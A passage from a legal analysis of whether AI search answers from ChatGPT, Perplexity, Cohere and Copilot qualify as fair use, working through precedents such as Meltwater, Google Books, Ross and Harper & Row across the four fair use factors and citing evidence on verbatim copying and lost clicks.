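AI search answers resemble Meltwater in giving the user the substance of the article directly. Google's book search told people about a book so that they could decide whether to get it, whereas ChatGPT tells people what the article says. Although a snippet can also contain the one fact a person was looking for, Leval approved snippets as a way of judging a book's relevance, and a person using AI search usually wants an answer.

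In another respect the AI tools resemble neither group. Meltwater's clients and Google's users saw the authors' own words, in small pieces. Someone who reads an AI search answer may see none of the author's words and most of the substance. Much therefore depends on the question, as these examples suggest:

| User's question | What the answer gives | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Which papers have reviewed the new MoMA show? | A linked list of reviews with a line on what each covers | *Authors Guild v. Google*, because the answer helps the user choose what to read |
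| When did Hurricane Helene make landfall? | A time and place, from three reports | None is close; the hidden copying is like Google's, but the user gets the fact and may leave |
| What did the critics think of the MoMA show? | Several opinions, reworded and compared | Between the two groups; the comparison is new, but the opinions are what the critics were selling |
| What does this magazine feature say? | A long summary that follows the feature from start to finish | *Meltwater*, or the abstracts in *Nihon* |

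The *Nihon* court also decided the first factor against the company that sold the abstracts, because its translations added almost nothing new. In both *Nihon* and *Meltwater*, the company delivered the publisher's own expression, and publishers have their strongest case today against companies that do this.

### OpenAI's argument and the answers to it

OpenAI wants Judge Stein to treat Browse as closer to Google's book search. Its argument on the first fair use factor has a few premises, each of which can fail separately.

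OpenAI first argues that the purposes differ, because publishers report the news and try to engage readers, whereas Browse is "an interactive research tool". OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to read fifty sources on hurricanes, headphones or House hearings and gets back the key facts with links.

According to Diab's summary of their claims, the publishers suing Cohere and Perplexity say the answers merely duplicate their content and divert people from their sites so that the AI company can make money from them. Under *Warhol*, the court has to decide how broadly to describe each purpose. The labels "research tool" and "newspaper" don't settle the question, since "fine art" and "magazine photograph" also sounded like different purposes. A publisher of headphone reviews can point out that people read reviews and ask ChatGPT for the same reason, to decide which pair to buy.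 In *Infinity Broadcast v. Kirkwood* (1998), the Second Circuit rejected a fair use defense based on a difference in purpose from a man who relayed distant radio stations over the telephone. The court wrote that "difference in purpose is not quite the same thing as transformation", even though his customers mostly wanted information, such as whether a station had run their advertisement.

OpenAI can fairly reply that the defendant in *Kirkwood* passed on broadcasts unchanged, as TVEyes did with its clips, while ChatGPT can compare many sources. A comparison of fifty reviews shows a reader where they agree, which no single review can do, and no newspaper writes such a comparison for one person's budget and head size. This argument weakens as the number of sources falls, and it doesn't apply when ChatGPT answers from one article.

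OpenAI also says that Browse takes facts from the pages and writes an original response. That is plainly right for the museum's hours or the storm's landfall. It is harder to defend for a critic's judgment of an exhibition or a columnist's explanation of why a bill failed, because a writer's opinion is not a fact about the world, though anyone may use the bare idea behind it. The claim also depends on evidence of what the answers contain. If a publisher presents an answer that keeps a reporter's sentences, OpenAI cannot describe that answer as an extraction of facts, whatever it shows about its other answers.

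The third premise is that users never get access to the copied material, which OpenAI calls "internal use". That describes Google and HathiTrust accurately, but the judges in those cases also found that the service built on the hidden copies served a different purpose from the books. Keeping the copies from the public has not been enough by itself. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company photocopied whole journal articles to keep in their files for research. The public never saw the photocopies, and researchers mostly want facts and ideas from a chemistry paper, yet the Second Circuit held that the copying was not fair use. OpenAI can distinguish the case because the Texaco scientists kept the articles to read as articles. The publishers can respond that ChatGPT does much the same thing faster.

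Finally, OpenAI says that courts already recognize extracting unprotected material as a purpose that favours fair use. Two of the decisions it cites support this point but also show its limits. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), Wisconsin towns kept their property-tax data in a copyrighted database program. WIREdata wanted the data for estate agents, and the program's owner tried to stop the towns from releasing it. Judge Richard Posner wrote that copying the program's structure would be fair if that were the only way to get the data out. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own cartridges run on Sega's console, then wrote its own games. The Ninth Circuit allowed this because Accolade had no other way to study the unprotected parts of the code.

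Accolade competed with Sega, so competition does not rule out this defence. But the need to copy was central in both cases. A publisher can object that OpenAI could get most facts in other ways, such as from public agencies or by paying for a licence. It can also object that the owner in *WIREdata* had not gathered the tax data, whereas the newspaper sent a reporter to the marina. OpenAI would cite *Feist* in response to the last point. It has no equally simple answer to the point about alternatives, although software can't know what a page contains until it has fetched at least some of it.

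These premises rest on a broader appeal to the aims of copyright. OpenAI quotes *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, a 2006 Second Circuit decision about reduced images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead, for the idea that fair use ultimately depends on whether allowing the use would promote progress better than preventing it. Making facts available to everyone benefits the public, and judges do consider that benefit. But almost every library provides it too, and the Internet Archive's fair use defense failed despite it.

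The argument for a different purpose is strong when an answer takes a few facts from each of several pages. On the present evidence, most of the disputed copies are only search snippets from Bing, which OpenAI says it used to decide which pages were relevant. That use is close to the purpose Leval described for snippets. The argument is weakest when the answer substitutes for a single article that the publisher wrote to inform the same kind of reader.

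### The Copyright Office and the case for conversation

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, addressed retrieval in a May 2025 report on generative AI. It considered retrieval "less likely to be transformative" when its purpose is to produce summaries or abridged versions of the works it fetches, such as news articles, "as opposed to hyperlinks". It cited *Meltwater*, *Nihon* and *Penguin Random House v. Colting*, the ruling against children's retellings of famous novels, in support.

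The Office released the report as a pre-publication version, and its opinions do not bind judges. Diab points out that the report dealt with summaries only in passing. The comparison with hyperlinks is also unclear, since most AI search answers now include both a summary and links. The Office is evidently concerned with the summary, and a link below it does not change the summary's purpose. The report did say that "transformativeness is a matter of degree" and depends on what a tool does and how a company deploys it.

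Diab uses that sentence to argue the opposite. He thinks courts have gone wrong by looking at a summary on its own, as though ChatGPT or Perplexity only produced abstracts. Someone reading a Meltwater excerpt can click the link or move on, but someone reading an AI search answer can ask the tool to explain a name, rewrite the answer for a ten-year-old, turn it into a chart, or check it against other sources. Diab therefore compares these tools with Sony's video recorder, which people could use to infringe but mostly used for other things. On this view, AI companies offer automated help with searching and understanding, which no publisher sells.

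He accepts that it would weigh strongly against fair use if summaries were often mere abridgements and people often stopped after the first reply. The case for fair use improves if a large share of people go on to ask more. This can be measured, because the companies' logs record every follow-up question. An expert could take the sample of 20 million conversations in OpenAI's case and count how many of those that used Browse ended after a single answer.

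One weakness of the Betamax comparison is that Sony's customers did the copying, whereas an AI search company fetches and copies the pages itself. Under *Warhol*, a court also can't excuse one use because the same product has other, better ones. The follow-up about a ten-year-old may well be transformative, but the publisher can still sue over the earlier summary.

Diab could fall back on *TVEyes*, where the Second Circuit gave modest credit to a technology that let people access material more efficiently, but that credit was not enough to win. Perplexity has also made the argument harder for itself, because one of its blog posts, Diab notes, promotes its product as a substitute for visiting the original sources.

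### Two rulings from Philadelphia

In 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reached different outcomes in two cases about companies that had copied reference material to build search tools.

UpCodes runs a searchable online database of building codes. Those codes incorporate technical standards written by ASTM, a private standards body, so a builder may need to read ASTM's text to comply with the law. UpCodes posted the standards, and ASTM sued. In *ASTM v. UpCodes*, decided in April, the court held that UpCodes would probably succeed with its fair use defense. UpCodes had copied the standards word for word, but according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court found a distinct purpose in telling people "only what the law is". Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports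 that the judges cited a 2023 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which had also found fair use in a case brought by ASTM.

Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, suggested that the ruling might show AI companies a way to win, but doubted that applying it to them would be easy. The court only upheld a refusal to order UpCodes to stop while the lawsuit continued, so it predicted the result rather than deciding it. Sterne Kessler adds that the outcome depended on ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes was taking over its market. The facts are also unusual because a standard written into a city's building code becomes part of the law, unlike a news article.

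The other case is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up founded by three computer science students from Toronto, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short statements of each point of law in a case. As Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes it, Ross trained its system in these steps:

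1. It hired a company that produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions.
2. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, because these were an easy way to frame a question.
3. They graded each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" ones were most often those that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. Ross turned the memos into data from which its software learned which passages answer which questions.

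Ross's search engine showed lawyers passages from judicial opinions, never the headnotes. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled in 2023 that a jury would have to decide the fair use question. Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, reversed himself and held that Ross's copying was not fair use. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found the ruling puzzling because Bibas had acknowledged that the product's output was uncopyrighted opinions but had not considered *HathiTrust* or the Google decision. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026) notes that Bibas himself called the issues hard when he allowed an early appeal.

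Ross's lawyer opened the June hearing with *UpCodes* and told the judges that the ruling against Ross called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution", according to a transcript from the Third Circuit (2026). Sterne Kessler reports that he also conceded that, at some level, Ross's product and Westlaw were the same to a user. Thomson Reuters took a narrower position in its brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, accepting that such copying might be fair in some circumstances but not where the aim was a commercial substitute for the original.

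On 29 September the court ruled for Thomson Reuters. Montgomery-Reeves held that Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used 2,243 headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the opinion, the judges accepted under the first factor that training software was arguably a slightly different use from showing headnotes to lawyers, but they focused on the finished product. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same, which made its use "minimally transformative, at best". The judges distinguished Google's book search because it had a different purpose from reading books and could lead people to buy them, whereas Ross meant to replace Westlaw.

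This undermines OpenAI's third premise more than anything else in the recent cases. Ross never showed its copies to users, yet it lost on the first factor. If Stein analyzed Browse the same way, he would set aside the fetching and excerpting and compare what a reader gets from the newspaper with what that reader gets from ChatGPT.

He does not have to, because courts in New York are bound by the Second Circuit's rulings in *Google* and *HathiTrust*, not by Third Circuit decisions. Ross was also a weak defendant. It advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched. The opinion notes that Ross's system was not generative and wrote nothing of its own, and that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Brinsa warns against reading it as a ruling about ChatGPT, though he expects the court's method to spread.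 Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested in AI cases almost immediately.

Two advocacy groups have taken opposite sides on the ruling. Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, supported Ross in the appeal. In its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen says the court did "a disservice to fair use" and was wrong about merger, the rule that copyright does not protect a phrasing when there are very few ways to express the idea. The Copyright Alliance represents copyright owners, and its commentator Kevin Madigan wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

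Madigan's warning looks sounder for some AI search answers than for others. Courts have long distrusted copying like Ross's. Ross could have written its own questions from about ten million free opinions, but it used the headnotes to save time. According to Brinsa, the judges answered that "ease is not a justification for copying". A company that copies a newspaper's report to get the time of a hurricane's landfall is open to the same criticism, because the National Hurricane Center, a government agency, provides that information free. But if only one newspaper has discovered that a city ignored warnings about its flood barriers, AI search software can get the facts only from that newspaper until other reporters confirm the story. OpenAI's claim of need is then at its strongest, though this is also the article the newspaper spent most to produce.

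## How much of a page is copied and how much is shown

The second and third fair use factors concern the nature of the article and how much of it a company took. OpenAI argues that both favour Browse, because news stories are published and mostly factual, and because ChatGPT shows users very little of any one story.

### What kind of writing a news report is

The second fair use factor is the nature of the copyrighted work. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a case about former president Gerald Ford's memoirs, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the law recognizes "a greater need to disseminate factual works than works of fiction or fantasy". People need to repeat facts to discuss events, and some facts are hard to convey without the original words. The Court's example was Ford's description of the White House tapes as the "smoking gun", a phrase that is perhaps inseparable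 from the idea.

Factual works vary in how much expression they contain, though. The Court quoted a scholar's scale that ran from "sparsely embellished maps and directories to elegantly written biography". According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the news publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. These cover most of that scale. OpenAI points to one called "Colorado snow totals for Oct. 19, 2023", but the publishers' titles also include *Mother Jones*, known for long investigations, and the video game site IGN, whose reviews are largely opinion. OpenAI treats all of them as one class and quotes a copyright treatise to the effect that newspapers "typically contain little expression", a description that fits the snow totals much better than the game reviews.

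In the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), Judge Leval agreed that reporters create factual works, but thought nobody could seriously argue that others may therefore copy and redistribute their reports. In a footnote, he suggested the Supreme Court may have meant that people who write about facts often need to check, rely on or repeat them, and sometimes have to quote because a change of wording could change the fact. If a newspaper reported that a storm "overtopped" a levee, an answer saying that the levee collapsed would be wrong, so repeating the reporter's word is reasonable.

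On that reasoning, the factual nature of an article excuses copying a phrase more easily than copying a paragraph. An answer that also repeats the reporter's description of water coming down the main street copies more than accuracy requires. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Harper & Row*, where it thought some of the briefer quotations were arguably necessary to convey the facts, but that the magazine had gone further by also copying Ford's "subjective descriptions and portraits of public figures".

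Prior publication helps OpenAI. Courts give unpublished work extra protection because its author has not yet decided whether to release it, but a newspaper makes that decision when it puts a story on its website.

Neither point is likely to carry much weight. Leval remarked that the second factor has rarely played a significant role in fair use cases, and that he would have viewed Google's scanning no differently if the plaintiffs had written novels. OpenAI's better argument on this factor relies on *Sega v. Accolade*, a case about copying game code to study it. The Ninth Circuit found that the second factor favored Accolade because the protected code contained unprotected information that Accolade could not see without copying. By that logic, an article's factual content does more to justify the hidden copy, from which the software extracts facts, than to justify showing the reporter's sentences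 in the answer.

### The copy that nobody sees

Under the third factor, courts compare what the defendant took with the whole work, which for a news story is the article. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, the Second Circuit rejected the oil company's argument that each photocopied article should be compared with the journal it came from.

The Second Circuit has allowed complete copying several times, so a company that fetches a whole article does not automatically lose this factor. In the Google case, Leval wrote that the copying must be reasonably appropriate to a transformative purpose and must not give the public a competing substitute. Google had to scan every page because a search of only half a book could not reliably show whether a word appeared in it. The publishers come close to arguing that copying a whole article is enough to lose the factor. They told Judge Stein in October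 that OpenAI and Microsoft see a world where they can freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

After accepting the full scan, Leval considered the text shown to users. He wrote that in such cases the amount copied matters less than the amount of "what is thereby made accessible to a public" that might use it in place of the original. He reasoned that the third factor exists mainly because a larger taking is more likely to replace the work, and a copy that stays on a server does not by itself replace anything.

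OpenAI relies heavily on this rule. It says that Browse, which keeps its excerpts hidden from users, takes no more of a page than it needs to inform the answer. OpenAI's need to copy is somewhat weaker than Google's was, because a word search requires the whole book, while a question about when a storm made landfall requires one sentence of a storm report. Still, the software has to fetch the page to find that sentence. Keeping the full text after extracting the excerpt would be harder to justify.

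The US government filed a statement in September supporting fair use for AI training. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government argues that courts must judge each use separately and should not treat internal copying like public outputs that may reproduce protected expression. If courts applied that approach to retrieval, it would help OpenAI defend copying the pages it fetches but not displaying their words.

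The rule protects complete copying only if the copying serves a transformative purpose under the first factor. The scientists in *Texaco* kept their photocopies inside the company, but the third factor still weighed against fair use because they had copied whole articles for much the same purpose as any other reader. A company can also lose the benefit of the rule by designing its product to show users the copies. Cohere's "Under the Hood" panel does this by letting users open the fetched documents.

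A defendant can win the third factor and still lose on fair use. In 2025 Judge Bibas ruled against Ross, a legal search company, even though he found that the second and third factors favored it. He gave Ross the second factor because Westlaw's headnotes are not especially creative, and the third because Ross's users never saw the headnotes.

### How Google kept its snippets small

Leval approved Google's display only "as presently structured", and he listed the restrictions in detail:

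- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or three lines of a 24-line page.
- A search for a term showed at most three snippets from a book, with no more than one from any page.
- Repeating the search, or running it from another computer, brought up the same three.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten, about 22 per cent of the text.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all that a reader wanted.
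- It removed any book from snippet view if the rights holder asked.

The plaintiffs' lawyers hired researchers to get around these limits. The researchers spent weeks running different word searches on the plaintiffs' books but never reached 16 per cent of any book's text, and what they collected was mostly scattered fragments. Leval thought the order of the words mattered at least as much as the percentage, since even a complete book would be of little use with its words in alphabetical order. He added that a "coherent block" amounting to 16 per cent would raise a very different question, so the case does not establish 16 per cent as a safe amount.

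These limits are hard to transfer to news. Three lines of a book come to about 30 words, which is 0.03 per cent of a 100,000-word book but 3 per cent of a 1,000-word article. Three such snippets would show 9 per cent of the article. In *Fox News v. TVEyes*, the Second Circuit similarly reasoned that because most television news segments are short, a clip of up to ten minutes likely contained everything a client wanted to see.

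AI search software also selects text differently. Google cut its snippets by line, regardless of meaning, so a searcher could seldom follow an argument from one to the next. A language model is used to find the passage that best answers the question, and the user can then ask for more. Leval warned that the more control searchers have over which parts of a text they see, the greater the risk that the display becomes a free substitute for the book. Google turned off snippets for books where a single snippet might meet the searcher's need, but AI search tools are designed to meet that need.

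An AI company can reply that its answers usually show no snippets in Leval's sense, because the model writes its own sentences. If that is true of a particular answer, the answer shows no protected text, and the company has a stronger argument than Google did about the amount shown.

### A few hundred words from a memoir

*Harper & Row* shows that even a small amount of copying can be too much. Gerald Ford had sold the rights in his memoirs to the publisher Harper & Row, and *Time* had bought the right to print excerpts before publication. *The Nation* magazine obtained the manuscript without permission and published an article about Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon. *Time* then cancelled its excerpts and refused to pay the remaining $12,500. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Harper & Row Publishers, Inc. v. Nation Enterprises*, the article was 2,250 words long and quoted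 at least 300 to 400 words of the manuscript.

In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises*, *The Nation* had quoted a small part of Gerald Ford's memoir, which the Second Circuit called "infinitesimal". The Supreme Court found the copying substantial because the magazine had taken "the heart of the book". An editor at *Time* had described the chapters on the pardon as the most interesting and moving in the manuscript. Victor Navasky, the editor of *The Nation*, testified that he quoted Ford directly because a plain account could not convey the "absolute certainty" with which Ford expressed himself. The Court took this as evidence that he wanted Ford's expression and not only the facts.

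The quotations also made up about 13 per cent of *The Nation*'s article, which was built around them. The statute compares the copied text with the original, so this percentage does not replace the first. The Court treated the 13 per cent figure as a sign of how valuable the quotations were to the copyist, but it would not let a defendant excuse copying by pointing to how much of an article he had written himself.

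This weakens an argument that Diab makes for AI search tools. He thinks the second and third factors would weigh strongly against an answer that reproduced much of one essay or commentary, but he points out that many answers draw on several sources. Using more sources can give an answer a new purpose, but it does not reduce the amount taken from any one article.

The ruling against *The Nation* does not make 300 words a general limit, because it also relied on facts that would not apply to an AI search company. The memoirs were unpublished, and the magazine knew that its copy was unauthorized and meant to publish before *Time*. The Court said that even substantial quotations might be fair in a review of a published book.

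The heart of a news story is also harder to identify. In an exclusive report that a city ignored warnings about its flood barriers, the most valuable sentence may state a bare fact, which anyone may repeat. Under this factor, the heart has to be expression, such as a feature's opening scene or the line in which a critic gives the verdict. An answer that repeats a mayor's remark from a newspaper interview probably copies little or none of the reporter's own expression. When the Supreme Court set out the passages that *The Nation* had copied, it left out words that Ford attributed to other people. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group likewise remove quoted material before they measure how much of an article appears in the defendants' copies.

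### What the records show so far

OpenAI says it received only a Bing snippet for over 96 per cent of the alleged Browse copies. That helps its case on this factor, because a snippet is a small part of an article. But the figure is hard to weigh without knowing how many copies the publishers allege. The remainder could be up to 40,000 fetched pages if they allege a million copies, but no more than 400 if they allege ten thousand.

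For the remaining pages, OpenAI relies on the hidden excerpts and on the cap on words from any single source. Its brief describes the cap as a limit on what can appear in a "response" but doesn't give a number. A cap of 25 words would keep answers close to the facts, while a cap of 400 would let them copy a large part of most news stories.

The publishers have made less of their evidence about Browse public. PPC Land reports that in their September motion the publishers press the claims over retrieval and answers only against Microsoft, because they consider those claims against OpenAI unripe until the court rules on a pending sanctions motion. In October they filed a 76-page opposition arguing that retrieval is not fair use. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports in *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) that the full brief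 is under seal.

A newly visible allegation bears directly on the 96 per cent figure. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) describes a less redacted version of the publishers' motion, which alleges that OpenAI bought a copy of Bing's index from Microsoft and that Microsoft ran a secret crawler for OpenAI. An index can hold the full text of pages, so if OpenAI kept such a copy and used it to answer questions, counting only the snippets Bing returned would leave out most of the text OpenAI had. If OpenAI used it only for training, the allegation belongs to the other half of the case. Even if the publishers prove the allegation, they would still have to deal with Leval's rule about copies that the public never sees.

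Microsoft gave the publishers' expert 8.2 million Copilot conversations, of which 59,545 (about 0.7 per cent) shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*. Microsoft says it chose these conversations because they contained keywords connected with the publishers' websites, as The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot* reports, so the rate across all Copilot use is probably lower.

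Sixteen words is about one long sentence, or 1.6 per cent of a 1,000-word article, so a conversation in this group may show almost none of an article or a great deal of it. The low rate helps Microsoft as evidence of how its product behaves and how much harm it could do. It helps less under the third factor, where a court compares a particular output with a particular article. If one answer displayed most of a feature article, the other 8 million conversations would not reduce the amount taken.

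OpenAI's best-known numbers, including the 24 verbatim passages in 20 million conversations, describe "regurgitation", in which a model reproduces text it memorized during training, rather than quotation in search answers. The figures below also describe regurgitation. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to force out text from 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3 per cent of each. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and some model versions unavailable to the public. They extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles tested, and recovered an average of under 4.4 per cent of each of those articles.

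OpenAI compares the 4.4 per cent with the 16 per cent in the Google case. The first number is an average and the second is close to the maximum that anyone managed for a single book, so the gap is less significant than it looks. Neither number measures how much text Browse repeats. A model that answers from a fetched page has the excerpt in its prompt and doesn't need to have memorized it, so the amount it can repeat depends on the size of the excerpt and the company's limits. The closest equivalent to the Google researchers' test would be to ask ChatGPT many questions about a freshly fetched article and try to extract as much of its text as possible.

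### Four answers from one article

Suppose a magazine publishes a 1,000-word feature about a hurricane in a fishing town, in ten paragraphs of 100 words. An AI search tool fetches it for four users and gives each a different answer. The tool may have copied all 1,000 words internally each time.

| Answer | The article's wording on the screen | Share shown | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One fact: the storm came ashore at about eleven at night | None that copyright protects | 0% | Strongly for fair use |
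| B. Three sentences in new words about the evacuation, the flooded harbour and the lost boats | None, if the wording and structure are new | 0% | For fair use |
| C. A 60-word quotation in a 400-word answer | 60 words | 6% | Probably for, unless the quotation is the heart of the piece |
| D. Eight of the ten paragraphs, barely changed | About 800 words | 80% | Strongly against |

The factor matters for A and B only because of the hidden copy, since neither answer takes protected expression. But if B's three sentences closely follow three 30-word sentences of the feature, keeping their images and order, a court could count those 90 words as taken. B's share would then be 9 per cent, more than C's, even though B contains no quotation marks.

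The quotation in C makes up 15 per cent of the answer, slightly more than the 13 per cent in *The Nation*'s article. C is still much safer, because the feature is published, the passage is short, and the answer might need the writer's exact words to compare accounts of the storm. The fair use argument would be weaker if the 60 words were the feature's closing scene and the user had only asked what happened. A summary would have answered that question, and the fact that the feature is factual is no reason to copy its most expressive lines.

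D copies about the same proportion of its source as the output in the Cohere case, in which Command allegedly returned eight of ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article. It shows five times the share that the researchers in the Google case approached, in continuous prose and in the original order. Changing a few words in each paragraph barely reduces the amount taken. The second factor would not make D fair use either, whether the article were a plain news report or an essay, though the essay's author would have the stronger claim.

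A cap of 60 words per response would permit C and prevent D. But if the user kept asking for the next passage, fourteen responses could show 840 words, or 84 per cent of the feature. The Second Circuit judged Google's limits by what researchers could collect over weeks of searching, so a court that followed its method would add up the words shown across the whole conversation.

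## Whether the answer replaces the page in the market

The fourth fair use factor is the effect of the copying on the market for the original work. Courts consider both the harm from the copying at issue and what would happen to that market if everyone copied in the same way. In *Harper & Row* the Supreme Court called this the most important of the four factors, and the Second Circuit still called it "weighty" in the Google Books case.

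Many people who read an AI search answer never open the pages behind it, but that does not guarantee that the publisher wins this factor. A loss counts when people use the copy in place of the original. The Supreme Court gave an example of a loss that does not count in *Campbell*, where it described a parody so cutting that nobody wants the original any more. The songwriter loses money, as a playwright does after a savage review, but copyright does not protect either of them from ridicule.

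An AI search answer can cost a publisher money in three ways. Take the magazine feature about a hurricane in a fishing town:

| Who no longer comes to the magazine | What it loses | Whether the fourth factor counts the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A reader who wanted the writer's account of the evacuation and got it, barely reworded, from the answer | A visit, and perhaps a subscriber | Yes |
| A reader who wanted the hour of landfall and got it from the answer | A visit and the advertising sold with it | Generally not, after *Authors Guild v. Google* |
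| An AI company that would have paid to use the feature but fetched it for nothing | A licence fee | Only if the law recognises a market for that kind of licence |

The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of using its journalism to build "substitutive products", and the newspaper claims lost subscription, licensing, advertising and affiliate revenue. Affiliate revenue is the commission a shop pays when a reader buys something through a link on Wirecutter, the Times' review site. If someone learns from ChatGPT which headphones Wirecutter prefers and buys them elsewhere, the Times loses that commission. But the headphones' name is not protected expression, so this loss probably belongs in the second row.

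### The reader who only wanted a fact

Judge Leval accepted in *Authors Guild v. Google* that snippets would sometimes cost an author a sale. His example was a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A search for "Roosevelt polio" brings up three lines of a 1981 biography that give the year, 1921, and the student no longer needs the book. Leval did not count this loss because it occurs only when the snippet "conveys a historical fact that the searcher needs to ascertain", and Google could have taken the date from the book and stated it in its own words without infringing. He also thought that a few lost sales would not be enough to count against fair use, because the copying must have a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market.

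OpenAI tells Judge Stein that this passage "forecloses" the publishers' claim of harm from Browse. If anyone may restate the facts in a news story, it argues, copyright law does not recognise the loss of readers to those restatements, however many leave. In the part of its brief on training, it makes the same objection to the publishers' experts, who say ChatGPT replaces news content by satisfying demand for information.

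OpenAI also cites *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004). Critics of a company that sold secretive self-improvement seminars had put parts of its manual online in reports attacking it. The Second Circuit considered only the market for the company's "expression" and disregarded any business the company lost to persuasive criticism.

A publisher can reply that Leval was writing about snippets, which he considered too disjointed and incomplete to satisfy an interest in the author's writing except in rare cases. An AI search answer can give a connected account of an entire story. It can tell the reader when the storm came ashore, who stayed behind, why the harbour flooded and what the mayor said about it. That reader may have no use for the article, even though each item in the answer is a fact.

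The publishers' business also differs from the biographer's. Roosevelt's illness had been public knowledge for decades, and the book had plenty else to offer. A newspaper earns much of its income from reporting facts hours before everyone has them. This gives publishers a strong economic argument, but it helps them little under copyright law. Leval did not count the date because nobody owns dates, even one discovered this morning. The hot news claim was meant to protect the value of being first, but very little of it is left.

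The better reply is that Leval had already found Google's hidden copies transformative when he reached the Roosevelt example, and was asking whether the snippets undid that. If Stein finds that Browse copies articles for much the same purpose as the newspapers publish them, the publishers can argue that they should have been paid for the copying itself, whatever the reader took from the answer. The scientists in *Texaco* presumably also wanted facts from the journals, and the Second Circuit still counted the journals' lost fees.

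"Forecloses" is therefore too strong, because Leval said only that such losses will "generally" involve interests that copyright does not protect. His passage nearly settles the question for facts such as the museum's hours or the time of landfall. It settles much less when an answer retells a feature article, and it does not address licence fees.

### The reader who got the article

An AI answer most clearly replaces an article when it reproduces the full text, because the reader then has no reason to visit the newspaper's site for it. The *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the publishers of the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, describes a Copilot output from 22 March 2024 that contained the entire text of a Tribune article verbatim, one day after the newspaper published it. According to the complaint, the output showed far more of the article than a Bing search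 result would and had no prominent link to the Tribune's site.

Few people on the AI companies' side defend this sort of output as fair. The US government supports OpenAI on training, but according to Lowenstein Sandler, its position leaves room for liability where a distinct use "substitutes for protected expression". The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, went further in October. According to Rijo, it asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting neither party, arguing that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not.

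The argument is therefore mostly about how often AI answers copy articles. OpenAI and Microsoft point to how seldom their logs show copied passages, and a handful of copied articles would not meaningfully affect a newspaper's market. The publishers can answer with *Campbell*, under which courts consider the effect of "unrestricted and widespread conduct" of the same sort. The two sides would then disagree about what the conduct is. Widespread printing of yesterday's articles in full would ruin the Tribune, but widespread use of a product that answers questions and occasionally copies an article would do much less harm. *Warhol* requires courts to look at the specific use, which supports the publishers' description, at least for the outputs they can put in evidence.

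Closely reworded answers are harder to measure than verbatim ones. The companies' searches for matching strings of words miss them, yet they can replace an article just as completely. To estimate how many readers a publisher lost because AI answers used its expression, a study would need a sample of real answers, a comparison of each answer with its sources, and a way to know what the user would otherwise have read. No public study has all three.

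### What happened to clicks when Google added summaries

The best public evidence measures only whether people click through to websites. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,065 American desktop users who relied on Google and Chrome installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for a control group of 396 people. For another 374, it removed any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

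Google produced an overview for about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 38 clicks to outside websites per 100 searches, about 38 per cent fewer than the 61 made by people for whom the extension had hidden it. A revision in June put the reduction at 39.8 per cent, with a 34.5 per cent rise in searches that ended without a click, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

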